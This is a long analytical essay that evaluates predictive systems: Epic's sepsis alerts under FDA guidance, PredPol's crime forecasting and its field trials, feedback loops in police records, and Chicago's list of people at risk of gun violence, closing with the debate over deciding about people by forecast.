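The alerts are still mostly wrong. To catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar rate, about 24 false alerts for each true one. It also shows that the new model's discrimination depends heavily on the scoring method. Discrimination was 0.86 when researchers judged each stay by its highest score and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears.

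The definition of sepsis also creates problems that changing the alert threshold cannot solve. It counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as not having it, and an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, after which the patient can be recorded as having sepsis and the alert as correct. This feedback loop would make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the effect was small, but the old version was already sending alerts at all four sites before the switch.

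The researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis before they had a blood count, because the model needs one to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases.

Local training makes outside testing harder to interpret. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponds to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't choose its threshold from another hospital's results. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own tests, but note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Nobody has yet shown whether the new version reduces deaths.

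### Tools that did better

Wong and colleagues point to three other systems with higher reported accuracy than Epic's new version: COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS flagged 82 percent of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and agreed with 38 percent of those. Use of the system was associated with a median time to first antibiotic order that was 1.85 hours shorter.

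The high response rate matters as much as the accuracy, because an alert that staff ignore has no benefit at any threshold. The gain in speed is less certain, because clinicians may respond fastest to the most obviously ill patients, who would have had antibiotics early anyway. The developers also reported most of these figures themselves, from hospitals that had put effort into adopting the system, as MetroHealth had with Epic's.

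### The FDA's changing rules

Whether software like this needs the FDA's permission depends on the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. The Act excludes "clinical decision support" software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support a professional's decision, which the FDA takes to exclude issuing a specific diagnosis or directive. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

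The FDA published draft interpretations in 2017 and 2019, and Epic released its first model between them. The final guidance, published in September 2022, was much stricter than the 2019 draft. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains that it excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, and TechTarget reports that the FDA included sepsis prediction tools in its examples of software to regulate as devices. Epic released its second version about two months later.

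The FDA revised the guidance again in January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The main relaxation is that the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

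The FDA still treats sepsis alerts as devices. It no longer uses urgency to decide whether software merely supports a decision, but still uses it to decide whether a clinician can review the software's reasoning. The FDA argues that someone with a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time for that review. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours cannot. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for a March 2026 presentation, lists an alarm that analyses patient records to detect sepsis as a device.

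The FDA's guidance has had little visible effect on the software already in hospitals. In May 2026 the agency cleared a sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health, a company founded by one of the researchers behind TREWS. The company described it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. That implies Epic's model still had none, more than three years after the FDA had named such tools as devices. The guidance is not binding. It explains how the agency interprets the law, and the agency still has to decide whether to act against a particular product.

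The FDA has a reasonable case for not acting. Ordering hundreds of hospitals to switch off their alerts could hurt patients at places like MetroHealth, where the alerts seem to help, and the agency would struggle to review a model that each hospital trains differently. But it could ask Epic for results from a sample of hospitals, including those still on the first version, without ordering any alerts switched off.

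Financial incentives may change hospitals' behavior sooner than enforcement does. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for its monitor. The payment rewards a company for going through review, which Epic's customers had no financial reason to demand. But it also rewards use, as Medicare's old payments for mammography software did.

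## Software that predicts where crime will happen

Hospitals used Epic's alert to decide which patients to check, and police departments used software from a company called PredPol to decide which blocks to patrol. A hospital can usually work out afterwards who had sepsis. Police have a much patchier record of where crimes happened, because they know only about the ones that victims report or officers come across. PredPol grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. Its case went like this:

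1. Burglaries and car thefts cluster in certain places, and one often follows another nearby within days.
2. Software can pick out the next day's likeliest places better than a police analyst can.
3. Officers who spend their spare time in those places prevent crimes, so crime falls at no extra cost.
4. The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It uses no personal data, so it cannot single anybody out.
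5. Therefore, police departments should patrol where the software points.

The fourth premise serves as the safeguard condition, but it is a promise about the software's inputs and makes nobody responsible for watching the results. The baseline varies, because the company's supporters sometimes compared the software with an analyst's map and sometimes with no special patrols at all. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that recorded crime is a fair guide to where crime happens and that the officers had nothing more useful to do with the time. The risk falls on people in the chosen blocks whom officers stop for no good reason, and on people elsewhere who wait longer for the police.

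### Crimes as aftershocks

PredPol borrowed its model from the study of earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks nearby. A burglar who has had an easy night may likewise return to the same street. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police used in Los Angeles. It divides the city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates a crime rate for each:

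rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's constant background rate, which reflects whatever makes the place attractive to thieves. Each crime sets off θ more crimes on average, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the daily rate, tripling it to 0.03. The increase halves about every seven days and falls to 0.001 after a month. A second box with no recent burglaries but a background rate of 0.025 would rank below the first box today and above it three days later.

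Nobody knows which burglaries are aftershocks, so the program estimates the probability that each crime was an aftershock of each earlier one. It starts with rough values for μ, θ and ω, calculates the probabilities from them, and then uses the probabilities to calculate better values. It repeats these two steps until the values barely change. In the Los Angeles trials, the program did this every morning with the past 365 days of crime reports, then marked the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map for officers to collect at roll call.

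The software's map was updated daily but changed little. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97 percent of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62 percent were still there a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent for the human analyst's map. This suggests that much of the software's success came from the background rate, meaning it identified blocks that always have a lot of crime.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

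Mohler and colleagues first tested whether the software chose better places than the police forces' own analysts. In two districts of Kent, England, the software and an analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map per shift for 58 days in early 2013, and patrol officers received neither map. In Southwest Division, the researchers scored each map on the days when officers were carrying the other one.

| Share of target crimes that fell inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Boxes chosen at random |
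|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In all three places, the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. It also saved labour, since the Los Angeles analysts spent one and a half to two hours a day on their maps and the Kent analyst spent three to four.

The analysts were an easy baseline to beat, though. Mohler and colleagues also scored a crude method that marks the boxes with the most crimes in the past seven days. It caught 2.9 percent of crimes in Southwest, slightly more than the analyst did, and none of the analysts beat it by a statistically significant margin. A count over the whole past year would have been a more revealing comparison, because the software's own map changed so slowly. Mohler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar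 model beat long-term maps of homicide, but they do not report that test for their own trials.

Only Los Angeles tested whether better maps also lead to less crime. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received either the software's map or the analyst's each day, chosen at random. The two kinds of map looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two. Officers were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time, and to do whatever they thought best there. The trial covered 510 days and counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

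Mohler and colleagues concluded that patrols guided by the software cut crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect. Five of the seven authors had ties to PredPol: George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded it, and three others sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses all this. Random assignment protected the data from the authors' preferences, but those preferences could still have influenced which comparisons they published.

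### Where the 7.4 percent comes from

Mohler and colleagues estimated the 7.4 percent reduction from the software days alone, by fitting a straight line relating the number of crimes to the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes. Each extra 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrolling, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58. The baseline is therefore a day on which nobody patrols any box, not an analyst day.

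On analyst days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol went with 0.47 fewer crimes, compared with 0.98 fewer on software days. Both estimates are rough. The gap between them is 0.51 with a standard error of about 0.67, so chance alone would produce a gap that large more than four times in ten. Although the software's result was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, the difference between the two was not significant.

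The line itself is also a problem, because officers were given maps at random but the time they spent in the boxes depended on how much spare time they had. Officers have less spare time on days with a lot of crime, so those days would combine many crimes with few patrol minutes even if the patrols prevented nothing. A defender can answer that this should affect both kinds of day equally, and that the line was still steeper on software days, but that gap may be due to chance.

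Random assignment does allow a simpler comparison, which Mohler and colleagues did not report. Their tables contain the crime counts for both kinds of day:

| Division | Software days | Crimes per day | Analyst days | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 5.58 | 62 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 8.73 | 82 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 117 | 8.38 | 117 | 8.43 |

Overall, there was about 1 percent less crime on software days than on analyst days. If crimes vary randomly from day to day, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 percent less to 5 percent more. The trial was too small to detect the gain of roughly 4 percent that the two lines imply, and if patrols scared off burglars for longer than a day, that gain would have been even harder to detect. So these counts neither support nor refute the company's claim.

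Mohler and colleagues also projected that using the software across Los Angeles would save $17.3 million a year, against $8.2 million with analysts' maps, both compared with no patrols in the boxes. The software itself therefore adds at most about $9 million a year. These estimates include victims' losses and the costs of police, courts and offenders, but not the value of whatever the officers would otherwise have been doing or any cost to innocent people they stopped.

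### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Two independent experiments tested the idea behind PredPol with software from other companies or police departments. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model to forecast property crime for squares 400 feet across. Three districts got the model's maps, and three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols. RAND evaluated the experiment and found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups.

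The result is hard to interpret because the police never carried out the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but the meetings did not take place. By the end, the hours devoted to the project had fallen by more than 60 percent. With only six districts and erratic crime counts, the experiment could have missed a real effect even if the police had followed the plan.

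RAND found one encouraging result. In the first four months, property crime in two of the three districts was 35 percent lower than in the comparison districts. This covers only a favourable subset of places and months, and the difference did not last. The two districts shared a command, which put in about 2,000 officer-hours per district, compared with about 1,200 in the third. It assigned officers who did not have to answer routine calls, gave them a dedicated sergeant, and had them talk to neighbours after each burglary. If the difference was real, this extra effort explains it at least as well as the maps do, because the forecast squares changed so little that the police soon stopped re-estimating them every week.

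The forecasting districts also spent 6 to 10 percent less than the others. This would support the claim about cost if both groups had been doing the same work, as RAND assumed. But the project's hours fell by more than half, which would itself reduce spending.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, asked how officers should use a crime forecast. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. One group carried on as usual, without the software. In another, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. The other two groups also assigned a car to those areas for the whole eight-hour shift, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. HunchLab, the software, picked three squares, each 500 feet across, in every district every day. The experiment covered property crime for three months in 2015, then violent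 crime for three months.

Marked cars were associated with 31 percent fewer property crimes in and around the squares, but the result was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. Neither of the other approaches helped, and none of the three clearly reduced violent crime.

Areas this small almost inevitably produce such a wide range. In the five districts without the software, the areas it would have chosen had 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31 percent cut would have prevented about 21. Patrolling with five cars for eight hours a day works out to about 170 hours for each crime prevented, compared with about 17 hours implied by the line fitted in Los Angeles. The cars spent only part of each shift in the squares, but half the Philadelphia figure would still be five times the Los Angeles one. Crime also seemed to fall in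 the eight hours after the marked cars left, which would make the patrols more worthwhile if it was more than chance.

The claim that predictive policing costs nothing extra ignores the work officers would otherwise have done. In the Philadelphia experiment, the department paid no additional wages, but it took officers and marked cars from general duties, and unmarked cars from units such as drug squads. Ratcliffe and colleagues note that people elsewhere may have waited longer for the police as a result.

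Neither experiment is evidence against sending more patrols to high-crime places. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review that reported notable reductions in crime from 80 percent of such efforts. Instead of buying forecasts or patrolling as usual, police departments could therefore send patrols to the blocks that had the most crime over the past year. None of these trials compared forecasting software with that option.

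Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018 after five years, though the software had done best there. A superintendent told the *Financial Times* that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that the force had used the information to reduce crime.

### 23,631 predictions in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the software but rarely used it, which made the city a good place to check the software's forecasts. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, obtained the city's crime reports and the predictions for February to December 2018. Each prediction gave a type of crime, a box on the map and a police shift. Officers had been inside the box during the shift for 129 of the 23,760 predictions, and city officials said those visits were coincidences. The Markup excluded those 129 predictions and checked the remaining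 23,631.

It focused on the two most common kinds of prediction. Of 5,722 predictions of a robbery or serious assault, 32 (0.6 percent) matched a reported crime. About 0.1 percent of burglary predictions did.

No forecaster could have scored much higher than those low rates. The software issued 80 predictions a day, and Plainfield had only 336 crimes of the relevant types in ten months, a little more than one a day. If every one of those crimes had matched a prediction, the success rate would still have been about 1.4 percent, leaving aside predictions that overlapped. The rate was similar in Los Angeles's Southwest Division, where about one box in 100 had a target crime on the shifts when officers did not have the software's map.

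A fairer measure is the share of crimes the predictions covered, which was 34 out of 336, or 10 percent. This is in line with the 5 to 10 percent in Mohler's trials, although The Markup used slightly larger boxes and required the type of crime to match. The Markup judged the software only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The Markup had no analyst's map from Plainfield for comparison, so it could not tell whether the police would have done better without the software.

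The low success rate matters more for how officers act during a patrol. Of every 100 predicted boxes an officer visits, about 99 will have no such crime. Parking in a box for 20 minutes does little harm, but if the officer treats the people there as suspects because the software marked the place, nearly all of them will be innocent of the predicted crime.

PredPol's standard reply to figures like these was that a patrol may prevent the crime the software predicted, making an accurate forecast look wrong. The point is logically sound, so The Markup needed a city where officers did not patrol the predicted locations. Plainfield's officers almost never did, so deterrence cannot explain the software's failures there.

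To settle the question elsewhere, a department would need to record when officers entered and left each box, and withhold a random set of predicted boxes from them. Comparing the crimes that the public reported in the withheld boxes and the others would measure deterrence directly. Southwest Division came closest to doing this. The software's boxes contained 46 of 986 crimes when officers had the other map and 38 of 981 when they were patrolling the boxes. That is consistent with deterrence, but a difference of eight crimes could easily be chance. Few other departments could attempt such a test. The Markup obtained predictions for 38 jurisdictions, but only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to analyse.

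### How patrols shape the records

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect the data that people later use to train or judge it. Here, police send officers to a place because of a prediction, the officers record crimes there, and the records lead to more predictions for the same place.

Two invented districts, East and West, have the same amount of street drug dealing. The police record an offence only if a patrol sees it, and each of the department's ten patrols sees five offences a month wherever it goes. Because officers used to patrol East more heavily, the records begin with 60 offences there and 40 in West. A program ranks the districts by recorded crime, and the department sends all ten patrols to the higher-ranked one.

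| After | Recorded in East | Recorded in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 month | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 3 months | 210 | 40 | 84% |
| 12 months | 660 | 40 | 94% |

After a year, the records appear to show that nearly all the dealing is in East. The forecasts also look accurate, because every month the patrols find crime where the program sent them.

Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records stops the error from growing but doesn't correct it. If six patrols go to East and find 30 offences, and four go to West and find 20, East's share stays at 60 percent. Reports from the public also help. If residents of each district report another 20 offences a month whether or not police are nearby, and all the patrols still go to the top district, East's share levels off at 78 percent, still far from the true figure of 50.

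In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues analysed a version of this process with random patrols. They showed that if the program learns only from crimes that patrols discover, a district with slightly more crime ends up with practically all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. As a correction, they proposed discarding each discovered crime with a probability equal to its district's share of the patrols. In the example with six and four patrols, the program would keep 40 percent of East's 30 discoveries and 60 percent of West's 20, which gives 12 from each, the right answer. The correction works only if every district continues to get some patrols.

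Two years earlier, in *To Predict and Serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had applied PredPol's published method to drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread across the city and was about equally common among Black and white residents. The police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas, and so were the forecasts. The resulting patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime in the places they visited, the program predicted a steadily higher likelihood of crime in the areas it had already chosen.

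PredPol replied that it did not use drug offences because records of them depend so much on where officers look. This is a good answer for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trials, because the police mostly hear about them from victims. It is weaker for the assaults and gun crimes that the software also forecast in Plainfield. Reporting by victims is also uneven. The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41 percent of victims of violence had told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims.

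Deterrence would have the opposite effect on the records. If patrols prevent burglaries in a box, its recorded crime falls and the software eventually selects a different box. The two effects could partly cancel out, and nobody has measured which is stronger for the crimes that PredPol forecast. The model could not separate them because it did not account for where the police had been. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding patrol times and locations in future versions.

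### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best evidence on bias in practice comes from the company's founders. In their 2018 paper *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and Mohler compared the people arrested on software days of the Los Angeles trial with those arrested on analyst days. They found no significant difference in the proportions from each racial or ethnic group. Arrests across the divisions as a whole were unchanged or lower on software days. Police made more arrests inside the software's boxes than inside the analysts', but no more than the extra crime there would explain.

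This is useful evidence against the worry that replacing an analyst with the software would immediately make arrests more lopsided. But the study could not detect a bias that both maps shared. Both drew on the same police records, and the same officers patrolled with both. If those officers arrested Black and Latino people unfairly often, they could have done so equally with either map. Brantingham and colleagues accepted that the study could not show whether the arrests were fair in themselves.

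The trial was also a poor test for feedback. No division took part for more than eight months, and crimes that officers recorded on software days went into the files that the analysts used the next day, so a slow drift in the records would have affected both maps. Arrest data also leave out the more common stops in which an officer questions someone and lets them go.

Leaving personal data, including race and income, out of the software doesn't guarantee that patrols will fall evenly on different groups, because a place can stand in for the people who live there. In an earlier investigation, The Markup found that the software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents than the surrounding city or county. It also found that, in 11 jurisdictions, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had issued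 a prediction that day.

Supporters can fairly reply that burglary victims live in those neighbourhoods too, and that spreading patrols evenly would protect them less. This is a strong argument for patrolling high-crime areas, but only to the extent that the patrols prevent crime, which is the premise with the weakest evidence.

### The end of PredPol

In March 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department reviewed the department's data-driven programmes and could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime, because the records of its use were too unreliable. The city had hosted the software's main trial and had used it for eight years. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to the pandemic's effect on the budget, not to the campaigners who had opposed the software for years.

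Santa Cruz, California, began using the software in 2011, among the first cities to do so, and banned predictive policing in June 2020. Oakland followed within a year. Other departments had lost interest. The Markup quotes a 2019 thesis by Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using the software. Lalley wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

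Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, best known for its ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking had also bought HunchLab, the program from the Philadelphia experiment, in 2018. When The Markup asked about Plainfield, a SoundThinking executive said the company had not bought the code behind Geolitica's predictions. A police department that switched products therefore could not assume that evidence about the old one, good or bad, applied to the new one.

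### Britain's crime maps

The British government is now making a similar argument on a national scale. Its *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* (August 2025) announced an interactive map, due by 2030, that would use AI to predict where crime is likely to happen across England and Wales, with £4 million for prototypes. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the next phase, which aims for detail down to street level and will fund local pilots that aim to cut targeted crime by 30 percent, starting with knife crime. Only the methods that prove effective will become available nationally, whereas most PredPol customers bought the software before evaluating it, if they evaluated it at all.

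In April 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gave 27 police forces a map of knife-crime hotspots in cells of 0.1 square kilometres. It came with £26 million for measures that include extra patrols, live facial recognition and metal-detecting arches, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*. The justification is that most knife crime happens on the same few streets "over and over again". This is an argument for targeting long-term hotspots, which has better evidence behind it than daily forecasting. West Midlands police have used a model since April 2024 to forecast where knife crime is most likely over four-week periods. The College of Policing's *Knife crime prediction model* (2024) lists the practice as both implemented and "untested".

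How exposed these maps are to feedback depends on the data they use. Hospitals treat stabbing victims wherever the police are, so a map built on serious injuries would be fairly safe. But police find most illegally carried knives by searching people. The UK government's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026) presents crime mapping as a way to target enforcement, including stop and search. If forces then add the knives they find to the map, they will reproduce the feedback in the East and West example.

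Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether new police technologies are delivering the benefits their backers intended (*New inquiry*, 2026).

The planned national map would also use more kinds of data than PredPol did. According to the August 2025 announcement, it would combine information from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and "behavioural patterns of known offenders". The British government therefore cannot claim, as PredPol could, that its system would use no personal data. A map built from the records of particular people is closer to systems that rate individuals, such as Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence.

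## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

PredPol's software forecast where crimes would happen. The Chicago Police Department tried to forecast which people would become involved in them. On 26 March 2013 it sent its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, the names of 426 people whom it considered at high risk of gun violence. The case for the list ran:

1. People with close ties to homicide victims are much more likely than others to become victims themselves.
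2. A model can find these people in arrest records, so the police can concentrate on a few hundred of them.
3. The police will warn the people at highest risk and connect them with social services.
4. Fewer of them will then shoot somebody or get shot.
5. Therefore, the police should score people and act on the scores.

The baseline is the older practice, in which officers used intelligence and their own judgment to decide whom to watch. The third premise, that a high score will lead to help, is the safeguard condition. It depends on the unstated assumption that every district has help to offer and officers with orders to offer it. The people on the list bear the risk, since they may never have hurt anyone and may now attract suspicion.

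### Two counts from arrest records

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version of the score, which researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built with federal money. It used counts of a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. A person had a first-degree link if the police had arrested them together with someone who later died by homicide. They had a second-degree link if the police had arrested them with someone who had been arrested with a future victim.

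The model added up each person's links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose increasingly fast as links accumulated. For people with many links, the curve put risk at thousands of times the general public's. The developers did not trust figures that extreme, so they capped the score at "500+". Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to get its 20 highest scorers and everyone at the cap, but headquarters staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence information.

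The model forecast who would die by homicide, not who would kill. Neither count depended on whether the person had ever been violent. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year, and the victims came from these groups:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share who died by homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Other arrestees with a link to a past victim | about 17,750 | 64 | 0.4% |
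| Arrestees with no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents with no criminal record | almost 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

Arrestees with links to past victims were killed at about 12 times the rate of other arrestees, but it is less clear that the list predicted deaths better than the links alone. Three people on the list were killed that year. If everyone on the list had faced the same risk as other linked arrestees, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of three or more deaths. Even perfectly effective help for everyone on the list would have saved at most three lives. Helping every linked arrestee would have reached 67 of the 405 victims, but the police would have had to help about 18,000 people, more than 99 percent of whom did not die by homicide.

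### RAND's evaluation

Saunders and colleagues at RAND could not run a randomised trial because the department would not choose people at random. Instead they built a comparison group from arrestees who had links but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrest history, contact with the police and risk score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the list's (209 against 269), so they adjusted for that as well.

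The study found no clear difference between people on the list and the comparison group in their chances of dying by homicide or getting shot over the next year. The estimate for getting shot was 20 percent lower for people on the list, but the 95 percent interval ran from about 63 percent lower to 75 percent higher, so the study could have missed either a useful or a harmful effect.

Citywide homicides fell by about four a month when the list came into use, but the decline had begun before the list existed. The researchers found similar drops when they pretended that the list had started in any of the previous six months.

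The one significant difference between the groups was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on the arrests of nine people from the list and five from the comparison group, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking difference by chance.

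### What officers did with the names

The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and sat in on the meetings where commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their areas. In more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations they watched, nobody mentioned the list. Headquarters had told commanders to use the department's existing gang programmes where possible, and otherwise let them decide how to respond.

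Most districts chose to contact people on the list. Some sent officers to their homes, some told officers to approach anyone on the list they noticed, and some did both. People on the list were about 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have an officer record a street contact with them. Only one district formally offered help. Its commander or a deputy visited people on the list with someone from a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders. This district had less than 5 percent of the people on the list, and the researchers could not find out whether any of them received services.

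Department staff told the researchers that after a shooting, officers also looked for suspects on the list. This may explain the extra arrests, and catching people who shoot others is a real benefit. But the list had been justified by a different benefit, and the police were using a forecast of who would be killed to help identify killers. Saunders and colleagues doubted that the list had provoked more shootings, though they had dates for only five of the nine shootings that led to arrests.

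A simple calculation shows how much the missing help mattered:

lives saved = people on the list × their risk of homicide × share who get help × share of deaths that help prevents

The first two terms multiply to three deaths a year. If 5 percent of people on the list got help, and the help prevented half of the deaths among them, the list would save 3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075 lives a year, or one every 13 years. If the model found ten times as many future victims, the list would still save less than one life a year. Giving the same help to everyone on the original list would save 1.5 lives a year with no improvement in the forecast.

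### From 426 names to 399,412

The department responded to RAND's study that it was already using version 5 of the model. Saunders and colleagues report that, according to the developers, 29 percent of the top 400 people in a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the first version, about 7 percent were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The improvement may be real, but if the 29 percent includes arrests, officers who used the list to look for suspects could have made the forecast look more accurate than it was. The same kind of feedback loop can distort forecasts about places.

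According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. The inspector general also found that the programme had grown far beyond its original purpose and was scoring everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest was for violence. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

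People who had been shot but never arrested had no score, because the police kept identification numbers only for arrestees. This left out some of the people who most obviously needed help. According to RAND, about a fifth of homicide victims had no criminal record.

Later versions dropped the links to past victims. Version 5 used a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and how often they had been the victim of a shooting or assault. It counted arrests that never led to a conviction. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the database disproportionately listed people of colour. The inspector general noted that the database's racial make-up matched that of arrests in Chicago. This explains the disproportion but does not show that the arrests were fair.

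The promised help was supposed to come through a programme called Custom Notifications, which was meant to connect people at risk with social services. The scores were one of several ways to choose whom to approach. But people who received a notification could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again. Commanders could also use the scores to choose people for a separate programme that aimed to convict and imprison repeat offenders.

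Few of the people using the scores understood them. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for 16 percent. All sworn officers could look up the scores, which the department did not update between August 2016 and January 2019. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff did, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received scores.

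The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant period closed. It had received $3.8 million in grants to develop the models, but had made no plan to keep them running without the university. It kept Custom Notifications, which had never depended entirely on the scores.

### The case against deciding by forecast

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that failures like Chicago's are typical of predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. PredPol doesn't meet this definition because it ranked places. Chicago's list does, if the fitted curve counts as machine learning, but it is not one of the paper's eight case studies, which include software for deciding whom to jail before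 trial, whom to hire and which families to investigate for child abuse.

Their first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because umbrellas work and carrying one does not change the weather. Most decisions about people are harder. Two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because of poor grades and the other to move to another city, but tutoring would help only the first. A decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

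Wang and colleagues add six more objections. Developers often predict a stand-in, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people in the training data differ from the people being scored. Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Error rates differ between groups, and technical adjustments cannot fully remove the differences. People have little chance to challenge a score, and some learn to game it. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until their developers answer these objections, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time.

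Their evidence for such a general presumption is suggestive but incomplete. They picked the eight cases for their importance and available documentation, and for many of the 56 combinations of case and objection they had only partial or circumstantial evidence. They also accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including doing without it, would cause serious harm, so judging a system still requires comparing it with a baseline.

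Defenders of prediction argue that human judgment is inconsistent, slow and often biased, and that a biased formula may be easier to correct than a biased official. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), a British Ministry of Justice study, cites research from more than 30 countries suggesting that structured tools predict violent reoffending better than professional judgment alone. Wang and colleagues cite a contrary finding that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program widely used in American courts. But a formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137, so that finding counts more against complicated software than against formulas.

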